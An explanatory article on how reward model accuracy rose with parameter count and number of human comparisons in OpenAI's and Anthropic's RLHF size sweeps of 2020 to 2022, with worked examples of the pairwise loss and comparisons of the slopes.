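# How reward model accuracy rose with model size in RLHF studies of 2020 to 2022

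## What reward model accuracy is and how a size sweep measures it

A reward model is a language model that gives a response a single score, which should be higher for responses people like better. Developers train it on comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. They then use its scores to train or filter another language model, the policy, which writes the responses users see. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

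A team that builds a reward model on a fixed budget has to divide the money between parameters and people. It can train a larger model or pay for more comparisons, and it needs to know which adds more accuracy. Accuracy here means how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people chose. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published four papers between 2020 and 2022 that bear on this, because in each case they trained reward models of several sizes and recorded the accuracy:

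- Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked at OpenAI with people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post.
- Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, also at OpenAI, worked with long answers that cite web pages.
- Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared preference models, which is Anthropic's name for reward models, with plain imitation of good responses at each model size.
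- Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula for accuracy to Anthropic's data on which of two replies was more helpful.

Bai and colleagues also describe the practical question as a choice between investing in a larger dataset and investing in larger models. Both are expensive. Nakano and colleagues' contractors took about 10 minutes on average to make one comparison, because they had to read two answers and judge the references behind them. At that rate, the project's roughly 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours of paid work. Larger models need more computation, both in pretraining and every time the reward model scores a response. Among the models that Askell and colleagues used, pretraining the one with 52 billion parameters took four times as much computation as pretraining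 the one with 13 billion. According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), a study of preference datasets, researchers have reached no consensus on how many comparisons a good reward model needs.

### How comparisons become scores

RLHF has three steps: collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and train a policy against the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues gathered summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, including the current policy and the posters themselves, and asked hired labelers to pick the better of two summaries of the same post. To build the reward model, they took a language model already trained to write summaries and added a small output layer that returns one number. They then had the policy write summaries, scored each one with the reward model, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring summaries more likely. They also subtracted a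 penalty when the policy drifted far from its starting point, partly to keep its summaries close to the kind of text the reward model had trained on. A team can repeat these steps with comparisons of the new policy's output.

A simpler way to use the scores is to sample several answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, as Nakano and colleagues did with 4, 16 or 64 answers. This needs no further training but takes more computation per answer. With either method, mistakes in the reward model affect the responses.

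The middle step needs a rule for turning choices into scores. The usual one comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives each item a strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training rule from it by writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score. If the two responses have scores s₁ and s₂, the chance that a person picks response 1 is then

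P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, called the logistic or sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. That is the same as making the following quantity, the pairwise loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response).

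Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a score of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the implied probability that a person would prefer the chosen response is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the person had chosen the other response, the implied probability of that choice would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If the scores had been equal, the probability would have been 0.5 and the loss 0.69.

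The loss also determines how much each comparison changes the model during training. Its slope with respect to the score difference is σ(difference) − 1. The slope is −0.27 for a pair in the right order with a difference of 1, −0.73 for a pair in the wrong order by the same amount, and between −0.01 and 0 for a pair in the right order by 5. Most of the adjustment therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally.

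Askell and colleagues write the loss as log(1 + e^(bad − good)), which is algebraically identical. Both versions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability and loss as 1.5 and 0.5. A single score therefore means nothing on its own, and the raw scores of two reward models do not share a scale. For this reason, Bai and colleagues subtract each preference model's average score on a common set of samples before they compare models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, shows that the amount added to the scores can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted preference.

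The difference between two rewards indicates how likely the higher-scoring response is to be preferred. Nakano and colleagues interpret a difference of 1 as a 73% chance, as in the example, and Stiennon and colleagues interpret a difference of 0.5 as odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a 62% chance.

### Accuracy and the score gap

To measure accuracy, researchers set aside some comparisons before training the reward model. Accuracy is the share of these held-out comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. Random guessing would give 50%.

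Accuracy depends only on the sign of each score difference. Suppose two reward models are tested on the same four held-out comparisons. One scores the chosen response 0.1 higher in three of them and 0.1 lower in the fourth. The other orders the responses the same way, but with differences of 3. Both have an accuracy of 75%, but their average losses are 0.67 and 0.80. The second loss is higher than the 0.69 that a model would get by giving every response the same score. The second model's three correct orderings have losses of only 0.05 each, but its one confident mistake has a loss of 3.05.

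*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of how it trained its chat models, describes reward model accuracy as one of the most important proxies for the final quality of the chat model. How good a proxy it is probably depends on how a team uses the scores. If the team samples several responses and keeps the best one, only the order of the scores matters. If it trains the model with reinforcement learning, the gaps between scores matter too. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy improves slowly when the reward model's scores for its responses have low variance, meaning they are close together. A more accurate reward model is therefore not always better to train against, because accuracy does not measure variance. Dividing every score by 100, for example, would cut the variance by a factor of 10,000 without changing accuracy.

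Calibration, unlike accuracy, depends on the size of the score gaps. If a reward model is well calibrated, people chose the higher-scoring response in about 73% of pairs with a score difference of 1. Two reward models with equal accuracy can differ considerably in calibration, as the two models in the example would.

### Sizes, doublings and percentage points

To measure how reward model accuracy changes with size, researchers need a model family, meaning models of different sizes with the same architecture and pretraining recipe. Askell and colleagues used a family of seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. They pretrained each model on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Because all seven had the same ratio of width to depth, the number of parameters depends only on the number of layers, and is about 197,000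 times the cube of the layer count. The smallest model has four layers and 13 million parameters, and the largest has 64 layers and 52 billion.

In a size sweep, researchers train a reward model at every size in a model family on the same comparisons and measure each one's accuracy. Recent work still uses several sizes. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges.

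Here is an invented sweep over four sizes:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gain over the previous size | Doublings since the previous size | Gain per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 billion | 62.0% | | | |
| 1 billion | 65.1% | 3.1 points | 2 | 1.55 points |
| 4 billion | 67.9% | 2.8 points | 2 | 1.40 points |
| 16 billion | 71.0% | 3.1 points | 2 | 1.55 points |

The gain per doubling is the accuracy added each time the number of parameters doubles. For any two sizes, it equals the difference in accuracy divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the sizes. In this example, accuracy rises by 9.0 points over the six doublings from the smallest model to the largest, or 1.5 points per doubling. The sizes need not be a whole number of doublings apart. A step from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters counts as about 2.4 doublings. With more than two sizes, fitting a straight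 line through all of them is better than relying on the end points, although here the fitted line gives almost the same gain, 1.49 points per doubling.

Accuracy follows a log-linear trend when it falls near a straight line plotted against the logarithm of parameters, as it does here. Each equal gain then takes more additional parameters than the last. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 billion parameters adds the same 1.5 points as going from 16 to 32 billion, with one sixty-fourth of the extra parameters. The trend must eventually level off, because people disagree about which response is better and no predictor could match all of their choices. Extended from 71%, the line would reach 100% after about 19 more doublings, at about ten quadrillion parameters. A gain per doubling describes the range of sizes measured and becomes less reliable further outside that range.

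The same arithmetic applies to comparisons. Researchers hold the model's size fixed and vary the number of comparisons, usually by retraining on fractions of the dataset. Bai and colleagues instead used accuracy partway through training. Their preference models went through the data only once, so this gave a sense of what a smaller dataset would have produced. A team that has measured the gains from both parameters and comparisons can set them side by side.

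A gain of "1.5%" on an accuracy of 68% could mean 1.5 percentage points, which gives 69.5%, or a relative increase of 1.5%, which gives 69.0%. The difference is small for one doubling of model size, but over the six doublings in the table, gains of 1.5 points take accuracy from 62% to 71%, while relative gains of 1.5% take it only to 67.8%. The early papers write only "%" for gains in accuracy, which almost certainly means percentage points, since that is what one reads off a graph with accuracy on the vertical axis. Some papers also report changes in the error rate, which makes the same improvement sound larger. Going from 68% to 69.5% accuracy removes nearly 5% of the errors.

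### What a controlled sweep holds fixed

A team can attribute a rise in accuracy to parameter count only if nothing else changed with it. Models of every size must be trained on the same number and kind of comparisons. They must also be tested on the same held-out set, because some comparisons are much easier than others. *Llama 2* reports that reward models were more accurate on pairs where annotators had marked a significant difference in quality than on pairs where they had marked a negligible one. A reward model with 70% accuracy on easy pairs may well be worse than one with 65% on hard pairs. When all sizes share a held-out set, an unusually hard set lowers every model's accuracy but has less effect on the differences between models.

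A sweep's results also depend on how the models were trained before they were trained on human comparisons. Reward models rarely start as plain pretrained models. The summarization models had already been trained to write summaries, and Anthropic first trained its models on millions of ranked pairs of web text, a stage called preference model pretraining. If only the larger models in a sweep had received such a stage, its benefit would look like a benefit of size. Bai and colleagues gave it to every preference model in their family.

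Tuning effort is harder to equalize, and the papers differ on it. For their reward models, Stiennon and colleagues tried at least 7 learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each training step) and between 3 and 10 random seeds, then kept the model that did best on a development set. They did this because the order of the data and the initial values of the output layer affected the results. Keeping the best of several runs raises the reported accuracy a little, and more runs raise it more. If accuracy across seeds follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the best of 3, so a sweep ought to use the same number of seeds at every size.

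Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that they put less effort into tuning their two smaller sizes, 760 million and 13 billion parameters, than their largest, 175 billion. If the smaller reward models lost accuracy as a result, the measured gain from adding parameters is too large. Askell and colleagues used the same rule at every size, setting the learning rate for training on comparisons to one hundredth of that model's pretraining rate. The comparison is fair only if this rule suits small and large models equally well, and checking this would take a separate learning-rate search at each size.

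## OpenAI's 2020 summarization sweep

Stiennon and colleagues posted the earliest of the four papers in September 2020. They mainly wanted to train policies that write better summaries, and the size sweep takes up only a few sentences and one graph. The paper reports how much accuracy rose with each doubling of parameters and with each doubling of comparisons, both on the same task. The appendix has much more detail on the comparisons, along with results for two of the model sizes on several other sets of summaries.

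### The task and the comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They removed duplicates, posts from forums that a general reader would struggle to follow, and posts longer than 512 tokens. They kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, because a longer summary can cover more of the post and people may prefer it for that reason alone. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them about relationships.

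News articles were the more common test for summarization at the time, but copying an article's first three sentences makes a good summary. The labelers preferred those sentences to the reference summaries that came with the articles. Copying works poorly on the Reddit posts, so the team trained on Reddit and kept news for testing.

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour. For each comparison, a labeler read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. The labeler then rated which summary was better on a nine-point scale that also recorded confidence. Most comparisons went to only one labeler, so doubling the number of comparisons roughly doubled the number of judgements OpenAI had to pay for.

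OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons. The paper's appendix lists where the summaries in the final training set came from, with counts that add up to 64,709. The total was not easy to find in the version submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer inferred from the sweep's graph that there must be at least 64,000 comparisons.

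In about 44% of the comparisons, one of the two summaries was the poster's own, and in the rest both came from models. About 23% included a summary from a policy that the team had already trained with reinforcement learning. The first reward model trained on 10,790 comparisons, each pairing an output of a 750-million-parameter summarizer with either the poster's summary or another output of the same summarizer. Later reward models trained on 41,914, then 47,145, and finally all 64,709 comparisons, as the team added summaries from newer policies. Stiennon and colleagues write that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from.

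The researchers also tried to improve the data by removing some of it, but at this scale that generally lowered accuracy. Comparisons that labelers had marked with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was better than leaving them out. Dropping comparisons from the labelers who agreed least with others did not help either. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked for more analysis of how the quality and diversity of the training pairs affect the reward model. The sweep does not answer this, because it varies the number of pairs but not their quality or diversity.

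### Training each reward model

Each reward model began as a language model pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Stiennon and colleagues do not say how many tokens each size received. They then trained each model for one pass on the posters' summaries and added an output layer for scores. They drew that layer's initial weights at random with a variance of 1/(width + 1), where width is the length of the model's internal vectors. The standard deviation was about 0.022 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 0.014 for the 13-billion one. Using smaller weights in wider models keeps the initial scores on a similar scale at every size.

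The model then trained on the comparisons once, in batches of 64. The learning rate started at 0.000015 for the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and 0.000005 for the 6.7-billion one. The paper does not give the rates for the other five sizes in the sweep, or the number of random seeds at each size beyond an overall range of 3 to 10. It also does not say whether the sweep used the same tuning as the final reward models. Trying seven learning rates for every combination of model size and dataset size would have taken 196 training runs before any extra seeds, so the team may have used a smaller search.

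In a single pass with batches of 64, a model trained on 64,000 comparisons gets 1,000 updates and one trained on 8,000 gets only 125. If the sweep used these settings, models with fewer comparisons also had less training, so some of the gain from adding comparisons may have come from the extra updates. A team with only 8,000 comparisons could go through them several times and might get a more accurate model, though it would risk overfitting.

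### The two slopes

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 comparisons. They found that doubling the parameters added about 1.8 points of validation accuracy and doubling the comparisons added about 1.1. Multiplying each slope by the number of doublings gives the gain it implies over the tested range:

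| | Smallest | Largest | Doublings | Gain per doubling | Implied gain over the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 160 million | 13 billion | 6.3 | 1.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Comparisons | 8,000 | 64,000 | 3 | 1.1 points | 3.3 points |

Each doubling of parameters helped about 1.6 times as much as each doubling of comparisons. The gap in the last column is larger, a factor of 3.5, mostly because the team tested a wider range of model sizes than dataset sizes. The largest model had 81 times as many parameters as the smallest, while the largest dataset was only 8 times the size of the smallest. If the team had also varied the comparisons by a factor of 81, starting from about 800, the same slope would have implied a gain of 7 points.

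If the two gains add up, the largest model trained on all the comparisons would be 14.7 points more accurate than the smallest trained on 8,000. They may not, because larger models could make better use of extra comparisons or need fewer of them. The graph has a separate line for each dataset size, but the paper gives only one slope for parameters and one for comparisons.

The paper does not give a numerical accuracy for any model in the sweep. The closest it comes is a remark that the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data begins to approach the accuracy of a single human. The paper also gives no formula or standard errors, and it does not explain how the two slopes were calculated. They could come from a line fitted to all the points, from an average of the steps, or from the end points alone.

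The main problem with using an average slope to choose a model size is that the gain per doubling may vary with size. Suppose accuracy rose 2.4 points per doubling over the first half of the doublings and 1.2 over the second half. The average would still be 1.8, but a team deciding between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters should expect a gain of only 1.2 points from the larger model.

The slope for comparisons also depends on how the team picked the smaller datasets, which the team did not explain in the paper. If they drew the 8,000 comparisons at random from the full set, the datasets differed only in size. If they took the earliest 8,000, the larger datasets also added new kinds of summaries, and some of the 1.1 points may come from that variety.

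Stiennon and colleagues also do not say which held-out comparisons the sweep used. They held out about 5% of the posts and used 1,913 of these to select models during development. In the notes to the released data, they mark the two parts of the held-out set separately and say that they ran final evaluations only on the posts not used for selection. To select reward models, they also kept only comparisons where the labeler was confident enough for them to expect 80% agreement with the researchers. Accuracies measured on the posts used for selection would be slightly too high. Accuracies measured only on confident comparisons would be higher too, and both slopes would probably be steeper, because a better model gains less when many labels are close to arbitrary. Neither problem should change the ratio between the slopes much, so the ratio is probably the safer number to take from the sweep.

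Anthropic later trained its own models on the same comparisons, which provides a partial check from outside OpenAI. The best check within the paper is the two model sizes that the team studied more closely.

### Accuracy at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters

The team trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, each against a reward model of the same size, so the appendix has more results for reward models of those two sizes. The sizes are 2.4 doublings apart, so at the sweep's slope the larger reward model would be about 4.3 points more accurate.

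Stiennon and colleagues measured how often each reward model agreed with labelers on four sets of comparisons. In each set, a single model wrote both summaries in every pair, so a reward model could not do well just by recognizing which summary came from a better model.

| Source of both summaries | Accuracy at 1.3 billion | Accuracy at 6.7 billion | Difference | Gain per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
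| Reddit, 1.3-billion summarizer | 65.8% | 70.8% | 5.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion summarizer | 67.5% | 69.7% | 2.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Reddit, 6.7-billion policy after reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.3% | 4.9 points | 2.1 points |
| News, 6.7-billion summarizer trained on news | 64.8% | 66.5% | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |

The larger reward model was more accurate in all four rows. The average difference is 3.5 points, or 1.5 per doubling, which is slightly below the sweep's slope. The individual accuracies have standard errors of 1.1 to 2.1 points, so the variation in the difference between rows could be mostly noise. These results are consistent with a gain of anywhere from 1 to 2 points per doubling.

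Accuracy was lowest on summaries from the trained policy. Training against the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model had already pushed this policy's summaries towards high scores, and two samples from it are probably quite similar in quality. A reward model has to tell such summaries apart late in policy training, so a team that measures accuracy only on ordinary summaries will probably overestimate the model's accuracy at that stage.

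The news row tests transfer, because the reward models had trained only on Reddit comparisons. The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for the smaller reward model. In the main text, the smaller model agrees with labelers 62.4% of the time and the larger 66.5%, compared with 66.9% agreement between labelers. The gain is 4.1 points, or 1.7 per doubling, which is very close to the sweep's slope. The appendix also gives 66.5% for the larger model but 64.8% for the smaller, which cuts the total gain to 1.7 points. In the appendix, 62.4% is how often labelers chose the longer of the two summaries, so the main text's figure may well come from the wrong column, and the appendix figure looks more reliable.

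The news result may be weaker evidence than it first appears that accuracy rises with model size. Always picking the longer summary would match labelers' choices 62.4% of the time, and the two reward models beat that rule by only 2.4 and 4.1 points. Labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, but that figure has a standard error of 4.3 points, so it does not establish that the larger model agreed with labelers as often as they agreed with each other.

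The appendix also shows how much size helps without human comparisons. A summarizer can rank two summaries by how likely it is to generate each one. On the same four sets, increasing the summarizer's size from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters changed its agreement with labelers by +3.2, −0.2, −0.7 and +1.9 points. The average gain is about 1 point, compared with 3.5 for the reward models. Most of the benefit of size therefore appeared only after training on comparisons.

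### Edits, reversed roles and longer summaries

The remaining tests cover particular kinds of mistakes. In one, labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labelers chose between the original and edited versions. According to the main text, the reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the edited summary higher 79.4% of the time and the one with 6.7 billion did so 82.8% of the time, while people preferred it 84.1% of the time. The appendix gives 81.2%, 83.7% and 85.6%. Stiennon and colleagues do not explain the difference, and their 2022 revision still contains both sets of figures. In both sets, the larger model closed more than half of the gap between the smaller model and people.

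The appendix also separates edits that made a summary longer from edits that made it shorter:

| Edit | 1.3 billion prefers edit | 6.7 billion prefers edit | People prefer edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer | 86.8% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Shorter | 63.6% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| Gap | 23.2 points | 23.2 points | 12.4 points |

Both reward models accepted improvements much more often when they added words. People showed the same tendency, but about half as strongly. The larger model, with five times as many parameters, accepted more edits of both kinds, but the gap between the two kinds stayed exactly the same. Agreement with a labeler about the same pair, a stricter measure, rose from 62.1% to 65.5% on shortening edits but only from 79.6% to 80.2% on lengthening edits. Most of the bias towards longer summaries remained in the larger model.

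The reward models probably learned some of their bias toward longer summaries from the labelers' comparisons. OpenAI reports that its labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and that the policies ended up writing summaries of the maximum length allowed. People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own about 70% of the time, or about 65% after correcting for length.

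In another test, the team swapped people's roles in a summary, so that it had the wrong person doing something. The smaller reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and the larger one 97.2%. (The appendix lists 93.1% and 97.4%.) The 4.3-point gain matches the sweep's slope, but it is more impressive this close to 100% because it removes about 60% of the errors.

Reversed roles were one of ten tests that the team built from pairs in which one text ought to be better. The figures below, from the appendix, are how often each reward model preferred the text that ought to be better:

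| Should be better | Should be worse | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original summary | Same summary with roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Three random sentences, in order | Same sentences shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Post's title | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Post's title | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
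| Post's title | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Poster's summary | First two sentences of the post | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| Poster's summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Poster's summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| Poster's summary, embarrassing-stories forum | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The larger model did better on six of the tests and worse on four. The appendix gives no standard errors, so the small changes may be noise, but several changes are large. The larger model preferred a title to the same title written twice 26 points less often, which is not much better than chance. It was also worse at preferring the poster's summary to three sentences copied from the post. In these cases the worse text is usually the longer one, so the bias towards length may partly explain the drops.

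That explanation cannot be complete, because the last test gave the opposite result. It used a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. About two thirds of the time, the smaller reward model still preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end. It had probably learned that the phrase belongs in a good summary, since so many of the training posts ask for advice about relationships. The larger model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time.

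## WebGPT's 2021 sweep on long answers with references

OpenAI's next sweep was part of a project to train GPT-3, the company's large language model, to answer questions by searching the web. Nakano and colleagues again varied the number of parameters and comparisons. This time, doubling the comparisons raised accuracy far more than doubling the parameters did. Their largest reward model had 175 billion parameters, more than 13 times as many as the largest in the summarization sweep.

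### The task and the comparisons

WebGPT's policy works in a text-only browser. It issues commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. After browsing, it answers the question in a paragraph or so, using the passages it quoted as references. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

For each comparison, a labeler read two answers to the same question, each with its own references. The interface let labelers rate how trustworthy the sources were and mark how well the references supported each claim. For most of the project, labelers had to complete these steps in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, they just had to give a final rating on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Labelers were instructed to give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information,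 and then to whether it answered the core question. They did not have to check facts themselves. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge.

The team trained the reward models only on the final rating and merged "much better" with "better". They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its validation accuracy.

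Nakano and colleagues used about 16,000 of the roughly 21,500 comparisons to train the final reward models and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. They describe their sampling of answers as ad hoc. They had collected many of the comparisons to evaluate policies, for example when tuning hyperparameters, and reused them to avoid wasting data. The answers came from models of several sizes and training methods, but mostly from models with 175 billion parameters.

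The project had 56 contractors, and the five most active provided about half of the data. If they also provided about half of the held-out comparisons, some of the gain from adding comparisons may have come from the reward model learning their habits. A team with a larger and more varied group of labelers might gain less from each doubling of the data.

### Training at three sizes

Each of the three reward models started as a GPT-3 model that the team had already trained to imitate people using the browser. Several settings differed by size:

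| | 760 million | 13 billion | 175 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes over the human demonstrations beforehand | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Learning rate in pretraining | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 |
| Multiplier for reward model training | 1/20 | 1/20 | 1/60 |
| Resulting learning rate | 0.0000125 | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
| Comparisons per update | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Updates in one pass over 16,000 comparisons | 250 | 250 | 500 |

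Larger models generally need smaller learning rates, so Nakano and colleagues set each model's rate as a fraction of the one used in pretraining. At 175 billion parameters, they also cut this fraction to a third and halved the number of comparisons per update. They found that the fraction, called the learning rate multiplier, was usually the most important setting to tune. They tuned the two smaller models less, so those models may have had a less suitable multiplier.

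The team allowed up to six passes over the comparisons but chose when to stop by validation accuracy. At all three sizes they stopped after one pass, so repeating the same comparisons apparently could not replace collecting new ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this more directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human labelers. The large model scored policies' answers that had been chosen with the help of smaller reward models. Training the smaller models for four passes instead of one did not change the result, but one pass over four times as many comparisons gave substantially better answers.

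Another setting may have exaggerated the benefit of more comparisons. The team used a running average of the weights, in which each update kept 99% of the previous average, instead of the weights from the last update. With an eighth of the comparisons, the two smaller models would have had only about 31 updates. If the average began at the starting weights and the team did not correct for this, those weights would still make up 73% of it after 31 updates, compared with 8% after 250. The team did not explain in the paper how the average began. If it worked this way, the models with the fewest comparisons were partly untrained, which could have lowered their accuracy.

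Nakano and colleagues kept ties in the training data as "soft 50% labels", meaning that the reward model should give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. For a score difference of d, the loss on a tie is

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

The loss on a tied comparison is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1. Training on a tie therefore moves the two scores closer together. This helps the model learn which differences do not matter to people, but a tie has no correct order to learn.

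Ties also make accuracy harder to measure, because neither answer is preferred. The paper does not explain how the team counted them. If each tie counted as half correct regardless of the scores, and a fifth of the held-out comparisons were ties, a gain of 2 points on the other pairs would become 1.6 points overall. Both slopes would shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio would not change.

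### A small gain from 230 times as many parameters

Nakano and colleagues trained reward models of each size on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the training comparisons. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, and doubling the parameters raised it by roughly 0.4. If the full set was the 16,000 training comparisons, the slopes imply these gains:

| | Smallest | Largest | Doublings | Gain per doubling | Implied gain over the range |
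| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 760 million | 175 billion | 7.8 | 0.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Comparisons | 2,000 | 16,000 | 3 | 1.8 points | 5.4 points |

The largest model had 230 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the slope implies that it was only about 3 points more accurate. Doubling the number of comparisons twice would add slightly more. Going from 13 to 175 billion parameters would add about 1.5 points, less than doubling the comparisons once.

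The paper describes the trends with parameter count as noisier than those with dataset size, for both policies and reward models. Like the summarization paper, it shows reward model accuracies only on a graph and gives no standard errors for the slopes. The slope for parameter count depends almost entirely on the smallest and largest models, because there are only three sizes and the 13-billion-parameter model is close to the middle on a logarithmic scale. If the largest model's accuracy were 1 point too high at every dataset size, that slope would be about 0.13 points per doubling too high, or a third of the reported value. The same error at the largest dataset size would change the slope for comparisons by 0.3 points, or a sixth of its value.

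An error of that size is plausible. Even with all 5,500 evaluation comparisons, a single accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and differences between training runs would add to this. The true gain from parameters could easily be 0.2 or 0.6 points per doubling. But it is very unlikely to be as large as the gain from training comparisons, because the largest model would then have to be 14 points more accurate than the smallest, rather than 3.

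The larger GPT-3 models were considerably better at finding and writing answers, but only slightly better at predicting which answer a labeler would choose. The team trained policies of the same three sizes to imitate people using the browser, and scored their answers with a separate reward model. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the average score by about 0.13, and doubling the policy's parameters raised it by roughly 0.09. The smallest and largest policies were 7.8 doublings apart, so the gain from size adds up to 0.7, which corresponds to people preferring the largest policy's answers about 67% of the time.

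### Possible reasons for the reversed order

In the summarization sweep, each doubling of parameters added 1.8 points and each doubling of comparisons added 1.1, whereas in WebGPT doubling the comparisons added more. WebGPT had fewer comparisons, longer inputs and larger models, and any of these might explain the reversal. Nakano and colleagues did not test these explanations, and the two sweeps cannot separate them because all three factors changed at once. Noisier labels seem a less likely explanation, since agreement rates were similar in the two projects.

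Larger models would explain the reversal if accuracy rises steadily up to some size and then levels off, because the summarization sweep stopped at 13 billion parameters and could have missed the flat part. But both sweeps cover the range from 760 million to 13 billion, which is 4.1 doublings. At the summarization slope, WebGPT's reward models would have gained 7.4 points over that range. Their total gain up to 175 billion was only 3.1 points, so the largest model would have to be over 4 points less accurate than the one with 13 billion. If accuracy instead stayed flat after 13 billion, the gain before that would be only about 0.8 points per doubling, less than half the summarization slope. Leveling off may have contributed, but it probably cannot explain the whole difference.

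Experiments with smaller models also suggest that the difference has more to do with the data. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, trained reward models on the comparisons that OpenAI released from both projects. Three of the models came from Pythia, a family of open language models:

| Reward model | Accuracy on WebGPT answers | Accuracy on Reddit summaries |
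| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 410 million | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 58.7% | 62.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| Gain per doubling, smallest to largest | 0.3 points | 1.4 points |

These gains are close to OpenAI's 0.4 and 1.8, although none of the models has more than 3 billion parameters. Each WebGPT accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, because the test set had only about 2,000 pairs. Two chat models in the same study also fit the pattern. The one with 7 billion parameters was 6.6 points more accurate on summaries than the one with 1.1 billion, but only 0.1 points more accurate on WebGPT answers. This comparison is less controlled, because the two models were pretrained differently.

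*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) also found little benefit from size on the released WebGPT comparisons. A model with about 150 million parameters and a version of GPT-3 with an estimated 6 billion both reached 59% accuracy on pairs where models had written both answers. Always choosing the longer answer gave 57%. The smaller model scored each answer separately, while GPT-3 read both and named the better one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

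Having fewer comparisons could matter if large models need a certain amount of data before their size helps. In experiments with artificial labels, Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more data, the larger models generally improved faster. WebGPT's smallest training sets had about 2,000 comparisons, whereas the summarization sweep began at 8,000. If real labels behave the same way, averaging over WebGPT's dataset sizes would give a steep slope for comparisons and a shallow one for parameters.

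That threshold may not apply to WebGPT. Gao and colleagues' reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, and their task was following general instructions. They found that larger models do not pass the threshold with much less data, but they note that some of OpenAI's other internal findings contradicted this. The summarization sweep could be a better test, because it also included sets of 8,000 and 16,000 comparisons. If the amount of data explains the reversal, extra parameters should have helped much less at 8,000 comparisons than at 64,000. Stiennon and colleagues give only one slope for parameters, so their figures cannot be used to check this. The experiments by Qin and colleagues do not provide a clear test either, because they had far more summary comparisons than WebGPT comparisons to train on.

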